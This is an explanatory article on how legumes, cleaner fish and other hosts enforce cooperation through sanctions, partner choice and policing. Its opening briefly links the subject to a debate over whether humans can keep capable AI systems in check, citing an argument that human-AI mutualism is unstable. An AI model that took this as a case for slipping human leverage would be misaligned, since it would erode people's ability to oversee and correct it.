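# Host sanctions, partner choice and policing: how biological cooperation is enforced, when enforcement fails, and what this implies for human leverage over AI

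## What are host sanctions, partner choice and policing?

A pea plant feeds carbon to bacteria that live in nodules, small swellings that its roots grow around them. In exchange, the bacteria turn nitrogen gas from the air into ammonia, which the plant uses to make protein. Biologists call this fixing nitrogen, and they call the soil bacteria that do it inside legumes (the family of peas, beans, clovers and soybeans) rhizobia. A single plant usually carries several strains. Suppose one of them fixes no nitrogen. It still has nodules, and the plant still supplies them with carbon.

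The trade between the pea and its bacteria is a mutualism, a relationship between two species in which each does better than it would without the other. The plant is the host, the partner that houses or feeds the other and is usually larger and longer-lived. The bacterium is the symbiont, which lives in or on the host. Where neither houses the other, as when a small fish eats the parasites off a bigger one, both are simply called partners. Such relationships matter on a large scale, since legumes account for roughly half of all nitrogen fixation on land and a third of the protein that people eat, according to Porter, Dupin and colleagues (2024), in *Host-imposed control mechanisms in legume–rhizobia symbiosis*. But a partner in a mutualism can take the benefit and give nothing back. Host sanctions, partner choice and policing are the main responses that keep such partners in check.

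The subject has entered debates about AI because of a hope that AI systems which need human labour and infrastructure will stay good for people, who could hold them in check much as a plant does its bacteria. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) sets out this hope and disputes it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) draws on the same biology to ask when human help gives AI an evolutionary incentive to benefit people.

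### Why selection can favour a strain that gives nothing

Natural selection favours whatever raises fitness, an organism's success in surviving and leaving descendants compared with others of its kind. Fixing nitrogen takes a rhizobium a lot of energy. It uses 16 molecules of ATP, which carries energy in cells, for each molecule of nitrogen, and this work can compete with the bacterium's own storage and reproduction. Porter and colleagues describe a strain of bean rhizobia that gave its host more nitrogen after researchers knocked out its ability to stockpile a storage compound. Rhizobia that hold more of this compound survive longer in the soil between hosts.

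A bacterium that gets into a root can leave many descendants. One or a few cells usually start a nodule, and each infected plant cell can end up holding between a thousand and ten thousand membrane-bound packets of bacteria. In some legumes, the bacteria that fix nitrogen lose the ability to reproduce, but relatives in the same nodule that never began fixing nitrogen can still escape into the soil when the nodule breaks down.

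A rhizobium strain that had a plant to itself would gain little by not fixing nitrogen, because a plant short of nitrogen grows less and has less carbon to give. The problem arises when strains share a plant. Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, in *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, ask why a symbiont should spend resources on a service that helps its competitors on the same host. Oono, Denison and Kiers (2009), in *Controlling the reproductive fate of rhizobia*, call this a tragedy of the commons, because all the strains on a plant gain when it photosynthesises more, yet each might reproduce more than its rivals by leaving them to fix the nitrogen.

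Suppose ten strains each occupy a tenth of a plant's nodules. Fixing nitrogen reduces a strain's growth by 2 units but lets the plant make 10 more units of food, which it spreads evenly over all the nodules, so each strain gets 1. If all ten strains fix nitrogen, each receives 10 units, loses 2 and ends with 8. If one stops, it receives 9 and loses nothing, while the other nine drop to 7. The idle strain then leaves more descendants than its neighbours. Each of the others would also gain by stopping, but if all ten stop, they all end with 0. A strain that had the plant to itself would receive 10 units of food for every 2 units of growth it gave up, so stopping would only hurt it.

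Each pea seedling acquires its rhizobia from the soil, not from its parent, so an idle strain's descendants do not have to live on the descendants of the plant it harmed. This is horizontal transmission, the acquisition of partners from the environment in each generation. As Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017) point out in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, it means that the bacteria's fitness is not fully aligned with their host's. A strain that stunts one pea can do well on the next. Mutation also keeps producing such strains, because losing any one of several genes can stop fixation.

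Here, a cheat is a partner that takes the benefit, gives less than others do, and gains fitness by giving less. A single strain of rhizobia can be much more useful to one legume species than to another, so a strain that does little for a pea may simply be on the wrong plant and gain nothing from it. Such a strain is ineffective, and calling it a cheat would require evidence that it gains fitness by giving less.

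Several strains share the plant, but the descendants of a single bacterium usually fill a whole nodule, so a plant that can vary the supply to each nodule can treat the strains separately. This works less well in mixed nodules, which hold more than one strain. Only about 2 per cent of nodules were mixed in the pea experiments of Westhoek and colleagues, but Porter and colleagues report that figures around 20 per cent are common in the field and the laboratory, and that one nodule can hold up to six strains.

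### The terms, with an example of each

None of the words below implies intention. A "sanction" may be nothing more than a nodule that lets in less oxygen.

In a **host sanction**, a host responds to poor service from an existing partner by reducing that partner's resources or survival. For instance, soybeans penalise rhizobia that fail to fix nitrogen inside their nodules, as Kiers and colleagues found by replacing the air with a nitrogen-free mixture.

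**Partner choice** means choosing whom to deal with, or leaving for someone else, based on their quality. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but sometimes bite off healthy tissue instead. Clients prefer to visit cleaners that have treated them or another client well, according to *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* (Shou, 2015).

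In **policing**, some members of a group suppress other members' selfish reproduction. Honeybee workers, for example, can lay their own eggs, but other workers eat those eggs.

**Partner fidelity feedback** is the automatic return of benefit to a helper because its partner thrives, with no response aimed at cheats. The usual example is mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy. A mitochondrion that serves the cell less and copies itself more will displace the others inside that cell. But mitochondria pass from a cell to its daughter cells, so a lineage that wins inside a failing cell dies with that cell.

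How much feedback can achieve depends on who shares a host with whom. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* (2022) puts this in a formula. The return that a symbiont gets from its host's prosperity is

R·b·x + (1 − R)·b̄·x

where b is how much that symbiont helps, b̄ is the average level of help among symbionts under the host's control, x is how strongly the host benefits from help, and R is the relatedness of the symbionts in one host. At R = 1 they are all alike, and the return rises in step with a symbiont's own help. At R = 0 its own b drops out of the expression. Helper and idler then collect the same return, and only the helper has paid for it. The ten strains on the imaginary pea are close to that end of the scale.

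Shou uses a small example to show the effect of grouping from another angle. Twelve individuals, half of them helpers, live in two groups of six. A helper leaves one offspring and enables every other member of its group to leave one more. A cheat leaves two and helps nobody. If one group has one helper and five cheats, its next generation numbers 16, of which 1 is a helper. If the other has five helpers and one cheat, its next generation numbers 32, of which 25 are helpers. The helpers' share falls within each group but rises from 50 to 54 per cent overall, because the group with more helpers grows twice as large as the other. If each group starts with three helpers instead, their overall share falls to 37.5 per cent.

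Helpers therefore need to interact mostly with other helpers. Partner choice can bring this about directly, when a helper favours those who help. Feedback works only if groups already differ. Such differences commonly arise when each group starts from a single founder, whose descendants all help or all cheat, as in a nodule that grew from one bacterium.

### How the classification grew

Bull and Rice (1991), in *Distinguishing mechanisms for the evolution of co-operation*, first separated partner fidelity from partner choice. Partner fidelity was their name for the kind of model that then-recent work on cooperation between species had relied on. Its standard form is the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players meet repeatedly. Each does better in any single round by refusing to cooperate, but the other can penalise the refusal in later rounds. Bull and Rice proposed partner choice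 for a few natural cases that did not seem to fit this model. In partner choice, two individuals interact only once, and one of them can reward a cooperative partner over an uncooperative one before any exploitation is possible. Their candidates were the yucca with its moths and the fig with its wasps. These insects pollinate the flowers and lay eggs in them, and the larvae then eat seeds.

Legumes don't fit either description well. *Legume Sanctions and the Evolution of Symbiotic Cooperation by Rhizobia* (Denison, 2000) starts from the fact that legumes cannot consistently recognise parasitic rhizobia, which use the plant's resources for their own reproduction once established inside its cells. Because the plant cannot reliably tell good bacteria from bad before they enter, it cannot reward the good ones in advance. It can only respond to bacteria that are already inside, and sanctions are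 such a response.

In 2004 Joel Sachs and colleagues grouped the field's scattered terms under two headings, partner choice and partner fidelity feedback. By Shou's account, kin selection, reciprocity, host sanctions and policing all fell under one or the other. The scheme covered cooperation both within and between species. Partner choice could now operate before or after an interaction, so it included sanctions and policing. The meaning of partner fidelity changed too. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma responds to what its partner did, but partner fidelity feedback requires no recognition or conditional response. It requires only that the association last long enough for damage to a partner to harm whoever caused it. Archetti and colleagues later broadened partner choice further to include "screening", in which a fixed trait sorts partners. For example, yeast cells with costly adhesive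 proteins on their surface bind better to other adhesive cells than to cells that make none.

Authors still disagree about whether partner choice includes sanctions. Westhoek and colleagues reserve the term for what happens before a relationship begins and call the broader use confusing. *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* (2023) puts the boundary at nearly the same point, the start of resource exchange, and Porter and colleagues put it at infection. Shou uses the broader definition from the 2004 scheme. Authors also differ on individual cases, such as the yucca, which sheds flowers that contain too many moth eggs. Bull and Rice call this partner choice, Westhoek and colleagues call it a sanction, and *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (2010) treats it as a likely case of partner fidelity feedback.

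The narrow sense has the advantage of separating responses that depend on different information. A host that chooses partners in advance can avoid supporting a bad one, but it has to rely on signs of quality before it has received any service, and those signs can mislead. Rhizobia are hard to judge in advance because they begin to fix nitrogen only when the nodule is well developed, and the genes for fixing nitrogen are different from the genes for the signals that get them into the plant. A mutant can lose the ability to fix nitrogen and still produce those signals. A sanction responds to the service itself, so a false signal does not defeat it, but the plant has already built the nodule by then.

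Here, partner choice means picking a partner or leaving one for another, so a client fish that switches cleaners after being bitten is exercising partner choice. Sanctions are a separate category, and a plant imposes one when it cuts the supply to a nodule or sheds a flower with larvae in it. Policing refers only to members of a group suppressing one another's reproduction, although Porter and colleagues also use the word for what legumes do to their nodules.

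## When does punishing a cheat pay the host and keep its partners cooperating?

Sanctions can maintain a mutualism only if they meet two conditions. A cheat must lose more from the sanction than it saves by cheating, or selection will keep favouring cheats. The host must also do better by imposing the sanction than by tolerating the cheat, or selection will not preserve hosts that impose it. A response can meet either condition without meeting the other.

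### What a cheat has to lose

Some invented numbers show what it takes to make cheating unprofitable. Let a helper spend a fraction c of its resources on service and put the rest, 1 − c, into its own reproduction. A cheat puts everything into reproduction. The host detects it with probability q, and a detected cheat loses a fraction s of what it has, so a cheat keeps 1 − qs on average. Selection favours the helper when 1 − c is more than 1 − qs, or in other words when

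qs > c

If service takes 30 per cent of a helper's resources (c = 0.3) and a sanction halves a cheat's resources (s = 0.5), the host must detect more than 60 per cent of cheats. If the sanction killed every detected cheat (s = 1), the host would need to detect more than 30 per cent. A sanction that removed only a quarter of a cheat's resources would fail even if the host caught every cheat.

Cheating can also be partial. A strain that withholds a tenth of the service saves only 0.03, but if the plant responds only to nodules that supply nothing, q is zero for this strain and it still gains by cheating. A strain that withholds slightly more can then displace it, and service can fall step by step to the lowest level that the plant leaves unpunished. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, therefore argue that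 sanctions must respond even to small differences if slightly worse partners could gain by diverting resources to themselves. There is some evidence that sanctions do respond this way. Kiers (2006) held rhizobia to about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100 per cent of their potential nitrogen fixation and found that their fitness correlated with how much they fixed.

The loss s must be measured over the bacterium's whole life, including its time in the soil. A penalty inside the nodule has a large effect only if much of the bacterium's reproduction happens there. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* (2022) collects figures suggesting that it does. By one estimate, more than 99 per cent of the rhizobia in a soybean field are inside nodules. When soybean nodules age and break down, the bacteria they release can raise the soil population up to 200-fold.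 In one experiment, a strain that held 7 per cent of the nodules became ten times as abundant in the soil as where researchers removed the soybeans before the nodules broke down. A fivefold difference remained for five years.

### Why do rhizobia fix nitrogen at all?

In 2002, Stuart West, Toby Kiers, Ellen Simms and Ford Denison used a series of mathematical models to study this question. They considered two ways that nitrogen fixation might evolve without sanctions. A plant with more nitrogen might leak more useful substances from its roots, which would feed the bacterium's relatives in the nearby soil. A better-fed plant might also give its nodules more carbon, a mechanism called partner fidelity feedback. They concluded that neither mechanism could favour more than a little fixation, and that appreciable levels would evolve only if plants gave more resources to the nodules that fixed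 more, or kept those nodules alive for longer.

Feedback weakens as more strains share a plant, because each strain gets back a smaller share of the benefit it produces. In the earlier example of ten strains on a pea, a strain that gave up 2 units to fix nitrogen got back only 1 of the 10 it produced. With four strains, it would get back 2.5 units and so gain more than it gave up, even without sanctions. With five, it would only break even. So feedback can work only on a plant with very few strains. Leakage into the soil has a similar weakness, since other bacteria around the root can also use what leaks out.

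Sanctions avoid this dilution because the plant directs them at single nodules. But the bacteria inside a nodule share its penalty, so their kinship matters. If all the cells descend from one founder, a strain that stops fixing nitrogen bears the whole penalty. If it shares the nodule with a strain that still fixes nitrogen, the nodule's output falls by less, and both strains bear the penalty.

The earlier inequality can be extended to mixed nodules. If the cheating strain makes up a share R of the nodule, and the penalty grows in proportion to the nodule's shortfall, a cheat does worse than a helper when Rqs > c. With c = 0.3, s = 0.5 and a detection rate of q = 0.9, a cheat that fills its nodule loses 0.45, which is more than the 0.3 it saves. A cheat that fills half its nodule loses only 0.225, so it still gains by cheating. Mixed nodules therefore weaken sanctions unless the plant can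 also treat the strains inside a nodule differently.

### When it pays the host

None of this explains why a plant would impose sanctions. The plant itself has to benefit, and the obvious candidate is the carbon it saves. Ridding the soil of bad bacteria is not a reliable benefit, because the next seedling to grow there may belong to a competitor, which would enjoy the better soil without having helped to improve it.

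Cutting off a poor partner benefits the host only when the freed resources bring in more elsewhere than the partner was returning, by enough to make up for whatever the host loses in telling partners apart and treating them differently. Suppose a plant gives 10 units of carbon to each of two nodules, one of which returns 8 units of nitrogen and the other 3. The plant then cuts off the poor nodule and sends all 20 units of carbon to the good one. If the good nodule's output rises by 5, the plant gets 13 units of nitrogen instead of 11. But if the good nodule is near its limit and can add only 2, the plant gets 10 and would have done better to keep supplying both.

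A model by West, Kiers and colleagues in *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (2002) showed that natural selection can favour plants that give more to the nodules that fix more nitrogen, even if the plant then houses fewer bacteria overall. Foster and Kokko's model in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms* (2006) gave the same result. According to them, such choosiness pays when it does little harm to the host and its symbionts and when the symbionts vary enough in quality. A plant whose partners are all much alike should tolerate them, even if they are all mediocre.

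How much a sanction benefits the host doesn't determine whether it deters cheats. A plant that cuts a cheat's supply by a fifth may save useful carbon, but a cheat that saves 30 per cent by not fixing nitrogen still benefits from cheating. Killing every poor nodule would certainly deter cheats, but the plant would lose badly if those nodules had been supplying some nitrogen and it had no better use for the carbon.

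### If the bacteria have some control

In the models so far, only the plant controls how resources are divided. Akçay and Simms (2011), in *Negotiation, Sanctions, and Context Dependency in the Legume-Rhizobium Mutualism*, ask what happens if the bacteria can influence the division too. They treat the exchange as a negotiation, meaning a biochemical process that requires no foresight.

In Akçay and Simms's model, a plant has two nodules, each with a single strain. The flows of carbon into a nodule and nitrogen out of it keep changing slightly at random. A change persists if it makes both the plant and the nodule grow faster, and is reversed if it makes both grow more slowly. If one gains and the other loses, the loser shuts down the exchange, and both forgo its benefits until one gives way. How long each holds out depends on what it would gain by prevailing and what it loses by waiting. The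 nodule receives no carbon while it waits, but the plant still has its other nodule. Akçay and Simms call what the plant can get there its outside option.

For the plant, the fraction of the period p that it holds out satisfies

p × (current growth − growth with the other nodule alone) = (1 − p) × (growth on better terms − current growth)

Suppose a plant grows at a rate of 10 now and would grow at 11 on better terms. If it grows at only 6 with the other nodule alone, it loses 4 while it holds out and gains 1 for the rest of the period, so it breaks even by holding out for a fifth of the period. If it grows at 9 with the other nodule, it can hold out for half. A nodule that resists the change for 0.4 of the period would therefore outlast the plant that grows at 6, but would give way to the one that grows at 9.

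Strains differ in how long they hold out when bargaining with the plant and in how much extra nitrogen they supply when the plant temporarily sends them more carbon. A strain that holds out longer, which Akçay and Simms call "stubborn", extracts more carbon for its nitrogen, so it is a worse partner for a plant that has no other. A strain that supplies more extra nitrogen, which can be called responsive, helps the plant bargain with the other nodule, much as substitute workers help a firm during a strike.

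If the plant cannot redirect carbon during a stoppage, the more stubborn strain always grows faster and there is no effective sanction. If the plant can, the less stubborn strain may grow faster, but only if it is also sufficiently more responsive. The plant can do worse with two strains than with either alone when one is stubborn and responsive and the other is neither, because the plant then has a poor outside option when dealing with the stubborn strain. Akçay and Simms suggest that this could explain why barrel medic plants (a relative of alfalfa) sometimes did worse with two strains than with either one in an experiment by Katy Heath and Peter Tiffin.

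In the model, the plant also has a reason not to cut off a stubborn nodule completely. The remaining nodule would become its only supplier and could shift the terms in its own favour. The model leaves out the plant's ability to grow new nodules in the longer run.

The stubborn strain takes over the population even where the cooperative strain outgrows it on a shared plant. This is the most damaging result for the usual view of sanctions. The table shows the order Akçay and Simms found for a nodule's growth in the four possible pairings, from 1 (slowest) to 4 (fastest).

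| Strain in the nodule | Other nodule holds the cooperative strain | Other nodule holds the stubborn strain |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 1 | 3 |
| Stubborn | 2 | 4 |

On a plant with one nodule of each strain, the cooperative strain ranks 3 and the stubborn one ranks 2, where a higher rank is better, so an experimenter would report a working sanction. But in a population of cooperative bacteria, most nodules have cooperative neighbours and rank 1, so a rare stubborn mutant, at rank 2, spreads. Once the stubborn strain is common, most of its nodules rank 4, and a rare cooperative strain, at rank 3, cannot spread. Cooperative strains do badly together because the plant can make two responsive nodules compete with each other.

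With partner fidelity feedback, a nodule's fitness in this model also rises with the growth of its plant. This strongly favours responsiveness and weakens selection for stubbornness, but does not eliminate it. Cooperative strains can then persist if the feedback is strong enough and responsive strains also tend to be less stubborn. Akçay and Simms therefore agree with West, Kiers, Simms and Denison that feedback alone is not enough, but they deny that sanctions alone are enough.

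Who is right depends on how much control rhizobia have. Plants are known to control the oxygen and carbon that enter a nodule. Much less is known about any control the bacteria have, and nobody has identified a gene for stubbornness or responsiveness. Akçay and Simms propose looking for the effects of these traits instead. If strains differ in stubbornness, then among genetically identical plants that each carry a single strain, the plants that grow worst should have the rhizobia that do best. Whatever the result of that test, the standard experiment shows only that a better strain beats a worse one on the same plant. To tell whether the better strain would last in the population, one also has to know how each does among its own kind.

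### Markets and screening

Outside options are also central to the theory of biological markets, which compares partners to traders. *Biological markets* (Noë and Hammerstein, 1994) introduces the theory with two imaginary animals. A snake, the "boa constructor", guards a nest in the desert. A "shadowbird" that lays in the same nest shades the eggs with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A bird with a nest can raise six young, but growing a short tail reduces that number by one and growing a long tail reduces it by three.

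If only one bird applies, the snake does best to accept it whatever its tail length, so the bird grows a short tail and ends with 5 instead of 3. If two apply, the snake can take the one with the longer tail. Two short-tailed birds would each have an even chance of the nest and average 2. But if one grows a long tail, it is sure of the nest and gets 3, while the other gets −1 because it grew a short tail and found no nest. Both therefore grow long tails and average 0. The snake gets better service without punishing either bird, because it has two to choose from and can compare them.

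With many traders on each side, the result depends on their relative numbers and on how easily choosers can compare offers. When comparison is easy, poor service can remain stable until the ratio of suppliers to choosers passes a critical value. With the shadowbird's numbers, Noë and Hammerstein's formula gives a critical ratio of about five birds to three snakes. When comparison is hard, choosers that accept anything and suppliers that offer little can persist however many suppliers there are. A population of selective choosers and good suppliers may also be stable under these conditions, so the outcome can depend on the population's initial makeup.

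Some observed animal behaviour fits the theory. Male scorpionflies offer females dead insects as mating gifts. Females reject small gifts when many males are offering, and accept any gift when few are. Caterpillars of some butterflies feed sugary fluid to ants that protect them, and a lone caterpillar produced more when the number of ants rose from one to two, but less when there were many. These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, because Noë and Hammerstein looked for systems in which comparing partners seemed easy. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) repeats the central point that mutual benefit is not enough to explain a trade, because an organism may reject it for a better offer.

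The 1994 model deliberately leaves out cheating. It applies to offers that a partner cannot withdraw or reduce once made, such as a tail that has already grown. A rhizobium outside a root has made no such offer, and a plant cannot compare the nitrogen that two strains will supply later.

Some hosts can get around that problem by screening. *Let the right one in* (Archetti, Ubeda and colleagues, 2011) borrows the idea from economics, where someone who cannot observe quality sets terms that only the right people will find worth accepting. Suppose a useful symbiont loses 2 units by getting into a host, a useless one loses 6, and either gains 4 by living there. Entering leaves the useful one 2 units better off and the useless one 2 units worse off. The host needs no signal from either, and it never has to detect or punish a cheat. The paper's possible examples include the bobtail squid, which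 houses light-producing bacteria, plants that house ants, and the many animals and plants that produce reactive oxygen species, chemicals that can damage cells.

The scheme works only if entry is harder for a useless partner than for a useful one. In peas, this doesn't seem to be the case. Westhoek and colleagues made a strain that differed from a normal one only in its inability to fix nitrogen, and the plants could not keep it from forming nodules.

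### Why does choosiness persist?

Successful partner choice reduces its own benefit by making cheats rarer. Suppose a host loses 0.2 per cent of its growth for each percentage point of its partners that are cheats, and that being choosy prevents all of this loss but itself reduces growth by 1 per cent. Choosy hosts then grow faster than other hosts only while cheats would make up more than 5 per cent of an unselective host's partners. If choosy hosts push the share below that, unselective hosts grow faster and replace them, and cheats can return.

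Foster and Kokko simulated this process, letting the host's choosiness evolve alongside the cooperation of both species. Each host divides aid among its symbionts in proportion to e^(bk), where b is a symbiont's cooperation, from 0 to 1, and k is the host's choosiness, from 0 to 3. At k = 0, all symbionts receive the same amount. At k = 3, a full cooperator receives about 20 times as much as a symbiont that gives nothing. Many unrelated strains share each host, so symbiont cooperation cannot evolve unless hosts are choosy.

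At first, choice and cooperation both spread. Then the symbionts become so alike that choosing among them only lowers the host's fitness. Hosts lose their choosiness, the symbionts stop cooperating, and finally the hosts stop cooperating too. The fitness loss that causes this is small. In one run that ended in collapse, choosiness never lowered hosts' fitness by more than 5 per cent, and the loss was less than 2 per cent when the symbionts' cooperation disappeared.

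Cooperation does not collapse if enough bad partners keep appearing. Foster and Kokko added symbionts each generation from an outside population that still varied in quality. When immigrants made up 1 in 100,000 of the symbionts, cooperation still collapsed. At 1 in 10,000 it rose and fell in cycles, and at 1 in 100 it was stable. Mutation also stabilised cooperation when, in every generation, a tenth of the symbionts at each level of cooperation dropped to the next level down. This is the paradox in the paper's title. Because cheats are present, hosts still gain more from being choosy than they lose, and their choosiness keeps the other symbionts cooperating. Noë and Hammerstein's market model also maintains variation, because it assumes that a supplier making a full effort still sometimes produces a poor result, so choosers always have something to choose between.

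Rhizobia probably provide such a trickle of new cheats. Mutations can stop good strains from fixing nitrogen, and *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) describes a second source, in which bacteria that never fixed nitrogen acquire genes from other bacteria that let them enter a root. Bacteria can divide within hours, while their hosts take months or years to reproduce, so new cheats can arise much faster than new kinds of host. Foster and Kokko add that soil and other surroundings can make even genetically identical partners differ, which also lets a host benefit from being choosy.

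The puzzle arises only if choosiness puts the host at a disadvantage, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does. *Managing Friends and Foes* reports a possible disadvantage in peas that carried both a fixing and a non-fixing strain. In mixed nodules, the non-fixing strain took up less space than the fixing strain on plants never exposed to aphids, but about the same space on plants exposed for three days. Defence and sanctions may therefore compete for a limited resource in the plant. But a host might also shed unproductive parts for reasons unrelated to cheats, as *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* argues for the yucca. It would then keep doing so however rare cheats became, without needing a trickle of them to maintain the habit.

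Poor partners are often common in real populations. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* examines why sanctions have not reduced the frequency of cheats, and new mutants may not fully explain this. Yoder and Tiffin (2017) suggest that hosts respond to their partners' signals as well as their performance, so selection does not act on performance alone. Sanctions may also weaken when poor strains are common. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* (2026) found that peas punished a less effective strain less severely when it held most of the nodules. Finding many poor rhizobia in a field is therefore weak evidence for Foster and Kokko's account, because they would also persist if sanctions often failed.

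## How do legumes punish root nodules that supply no nitrogen?

Experiments on soybeans and peas give good evidence that legumes respond to how much nitrogen a nodule supplies, and that bacteria in nodules that supply little leave fewer descendants as a result. Biologists know much less about how the plant detects a shortfall, or which part of its response harms the bacteria.

### From the soil to a working nodule

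A root that is short of nitrogen releases compounds called flavonoids into the soil. Rhizobia that respond to that plant's flavonoids move towards the root and release compounds called Nod factors. If these fit the receptors on the root's surface, a root hair curls around the bacteria and traps them. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* (Walker, Lagunas and Gifford, 2020) describes the usual route from there. The plant's cell wall breaks down where the bacteria are trapped, and a tube called an infection thread grows inward, with the bacteria multiplying along it. Deeper in the root, plant cells start to divide and form the nodule. When the bacteria reach these cells, plant membrane wraps around them as they leave the thread, and they become bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen.

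Bacteroids need oxygen because respiration gives them the energy to fix nitrogen. But oxygen also destroys nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, so a working nodule has to keep free oxygen very low while steadily supplying the bacteroids. A barrier around the nodule's interior slows the oxygen entering it, and the plant can make this barrier more or less permeable. Inside, leghaemoglobin, a protein similar to the haemoglobin in blood, carries oxygen to the bacteroids. It makes healthy nodules pink, while nodules that fix nothing are usually white.

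The leaves send carbon to the nodule as sucrose. The nodule converts it into small organic acids such as malate and succinate, which the bacteroids burn to power nitrogenase. The ammonia they make passes to the plant's cells, which use it to make glutamine and other amino acids. A plant could harm the bacteria in a nodule by cutting their supply of carbon or oxygen, or by attacking them with the defences it uses against disease.

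None of the early signalling depends on nitrogen. The plant therefore can't tell how useful a strain is until the bacteria have been in the nodule for a few days, as Annet Westhoek explains in the University of Oxford's *Pea plants make smart investment decisions that could help inform sustainable agriculture* (2021).

The signals keep many bacteria out. Barrel medic, for instance, forms no symbiosis with *Mesorhizobium loti*, which lives in the nodules of another legume, *Lotus japonicus*. But Walker and colleagues also describe clover rhizobia that had lost much of their DNA for symbiosis and could no longer form nodules on clover. When researchers gave these bacteria the Nod factor genes of an alfalfa rhizobium, the bacteria formed nodules on alfalfa, but the nodules fixed no nitrogen.

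Walker and colleagues still count this early selectivity as a defence against cheats, because it can restrict a plant to strains that suit it. Westhoek and colleagues treat it as a separate matter, arguing that it may keep out disease-causing bacteria that use similar routes into the root and may match plants with strains that work well in them, but that any of those strains can still mutate and lose the ability to fix nitrogen. The alfalfa case supports their view. *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* adds further support by citing evidence that some legumes block nodules caused by rhizobia that produce toxins, which a plant can detect at a stage when it is too early to detect a lack of nitrogen.

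### Soybeans in argon

In 2003, Toby Kiers, Robert Rousseau, Stuart West and Ford Denison tested whether soybeans penalise rhizobia that stop fixing nitrogen. Good and bad strains from the soil differ in many ways besides their nitrogen supply, so the team used a single good strain and took away the gas that it fixes. They replaced air, which is about four-fifths nitrogen, with a mixture of four-fifths argon and one-fifth oxygen that contained only about 0.03 per cent nitrogen. Nitrogenase runs at half its top speed when nitrogen makes up about 3 per cent of the gas, so the team estimated that fixation fell to about 1 per cent of normal:

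0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 3) ≈ 0.01

They did this at three scales. First, they compared whole plants in 11 pairs, with air around the roots of one plant in each pair and argon around the roots of the other, and counted the bacteria three months after planting. The plants in air had more rhizobia in their nodules, on the surface of their roots and in the surrounding sand. Sanctions could explain this result, but the plants in argon also had almost no nitrogen supply, so they may have grown badly and had less carbon to give to any nodule. That would be partner fidelity feedback, which requires no response to individual nodules.

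The second experiment dealt with this problem by applying both treatments to the same plant. The team removed the root tips of 12 soybeans so that the roots grew back in two halves, then placed one half on each side of a divided tank. One side received air and the other argon. After five weeks, the air side had heavier nodules with more rhizobia inside them, and more rhizobia in the water. The numbers on the root surface did not clearly differ between the two sides. The roots were also heavier on the air side, so the nodules there may have benefited from growing on healthier roots.

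The third experiment compared two nodules of equal size on the same plant. The team enclosed each nodule in a chamber 2 centimetres wide and supplied one with air and the other with argon for ten days. In six repetitions, the nodules in air ended up heavier and contained more rhizobia, both per nodule and per gram of nodule. Of the three experiments, this one provides the strongest evidence that soybeans respond to individual nodules.

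Overall, preventing fixation cut the rhizobia's reproductive success by about half. Bacteria from the split-root experiment that had fixed nitrogen also survived better than those that had not over the next five months in sterile sand.

The team thought it unlikely that the bacteria in argon did badly from their own lack of nitrogen, since plants send nitrogen to their nodules as well as taking it from them. They calculated that even without that supply, 1 per cent of normal fixation would have given the bacteria enough nitrogen to quadruple their numbers in ten days.

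Bacteria kept in argon differ from real cheats, so their halved reproductive rate does not by itself show that sanctions make cheating unprofitable. Without nitrogen, their nitrogenase keeps consuming energy and makes hydrogen gas instead, so they probably saved much less than a real cheat would. If they saved nothing, the halving measures only the damage done by the sanction, which is s in the earlier condition qs > c. With s at 0.5, a plant that detected every non-fixing nodule would deter cheating only if fixing nitrogen took less than half of a strain's resources.

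### Was oxygen the cause?

The team also measured oxygen inside the nodules to find out how the plant punishes them. Leghaemoglobin changes colour as it picks up oxygen, so they could do this by shining light through a nodule, without cutting it open. Within 48 hours of the switch to argon, the non-fixing nodules contained less oxygen than the nodules in air, and their barriers let less oxygen through.

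Oxygen fell inside the nodules that supplied no nitrogen. If the plant had mainly cut off their carbon, the bacteria would have respired less and oxygen would have built up. The team also flooded both kinds of nodule with oxygen, so that only carbon could limit respiration, and found no significant difference in how fast they respired. The nodules that supplied no nitrogen also became less permeable to oxygen, which doesn't look like an ordinary reaction to a shortage of nitrogen, because nodules become more permeable when there is less nitrogen in the soil.

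These results make reduced oxygen a good candidate for the cause, but they do not establish it. The team did not restore oxygen to a non-fixing nodule to see whether its bacteria recovered. With only six pairs of nodules, they could also have missed a modest difference in carbon supply. And the nodules had worked normally before they were exposed to argon, so the oxygen measurements apply to bacteria that suddenly stop fixing nitrogen. The plant might respond differently to a mutant that has never fixed any.

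### Partial fixers, and cells that cannot reproduce

Rhizobia that fix no nitrogen are rare in the field, but mediocre ones are common. The argon method can imitate mediocre rhizobia too, because changing the amount of nitrogen in the gas changes how much the bacteria can fix. *Measured sanctions* (Kiers, Rousseau and Denison, 2006) used this method to find the correlation between fixation and fitness mentioned earlier. The correlation is weaker evidence that plants penalize small shortfalls than that they penalize large ones, because a heavy penalty at the lowest levels of fixation could produce much of it.

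Sanctions were more severe when Kiers and colleagues added nitrate, a form of nitrogen that roots can take up directly. This makes sense if a plant with another source of nitrogen has less to lose by cutting off a poor nodule. But *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia*, a study of *Lotus japonicus*, found that fertiliser removed the difference in treatment altogether. The fertilised plants reduced their investment in rhizobia whether or not the strain could help them. The two results may be compatible, since a plant with some spare nitrogen can be selective about nodules, while one with plenty needs none. They also come from different species, which may respond differently.

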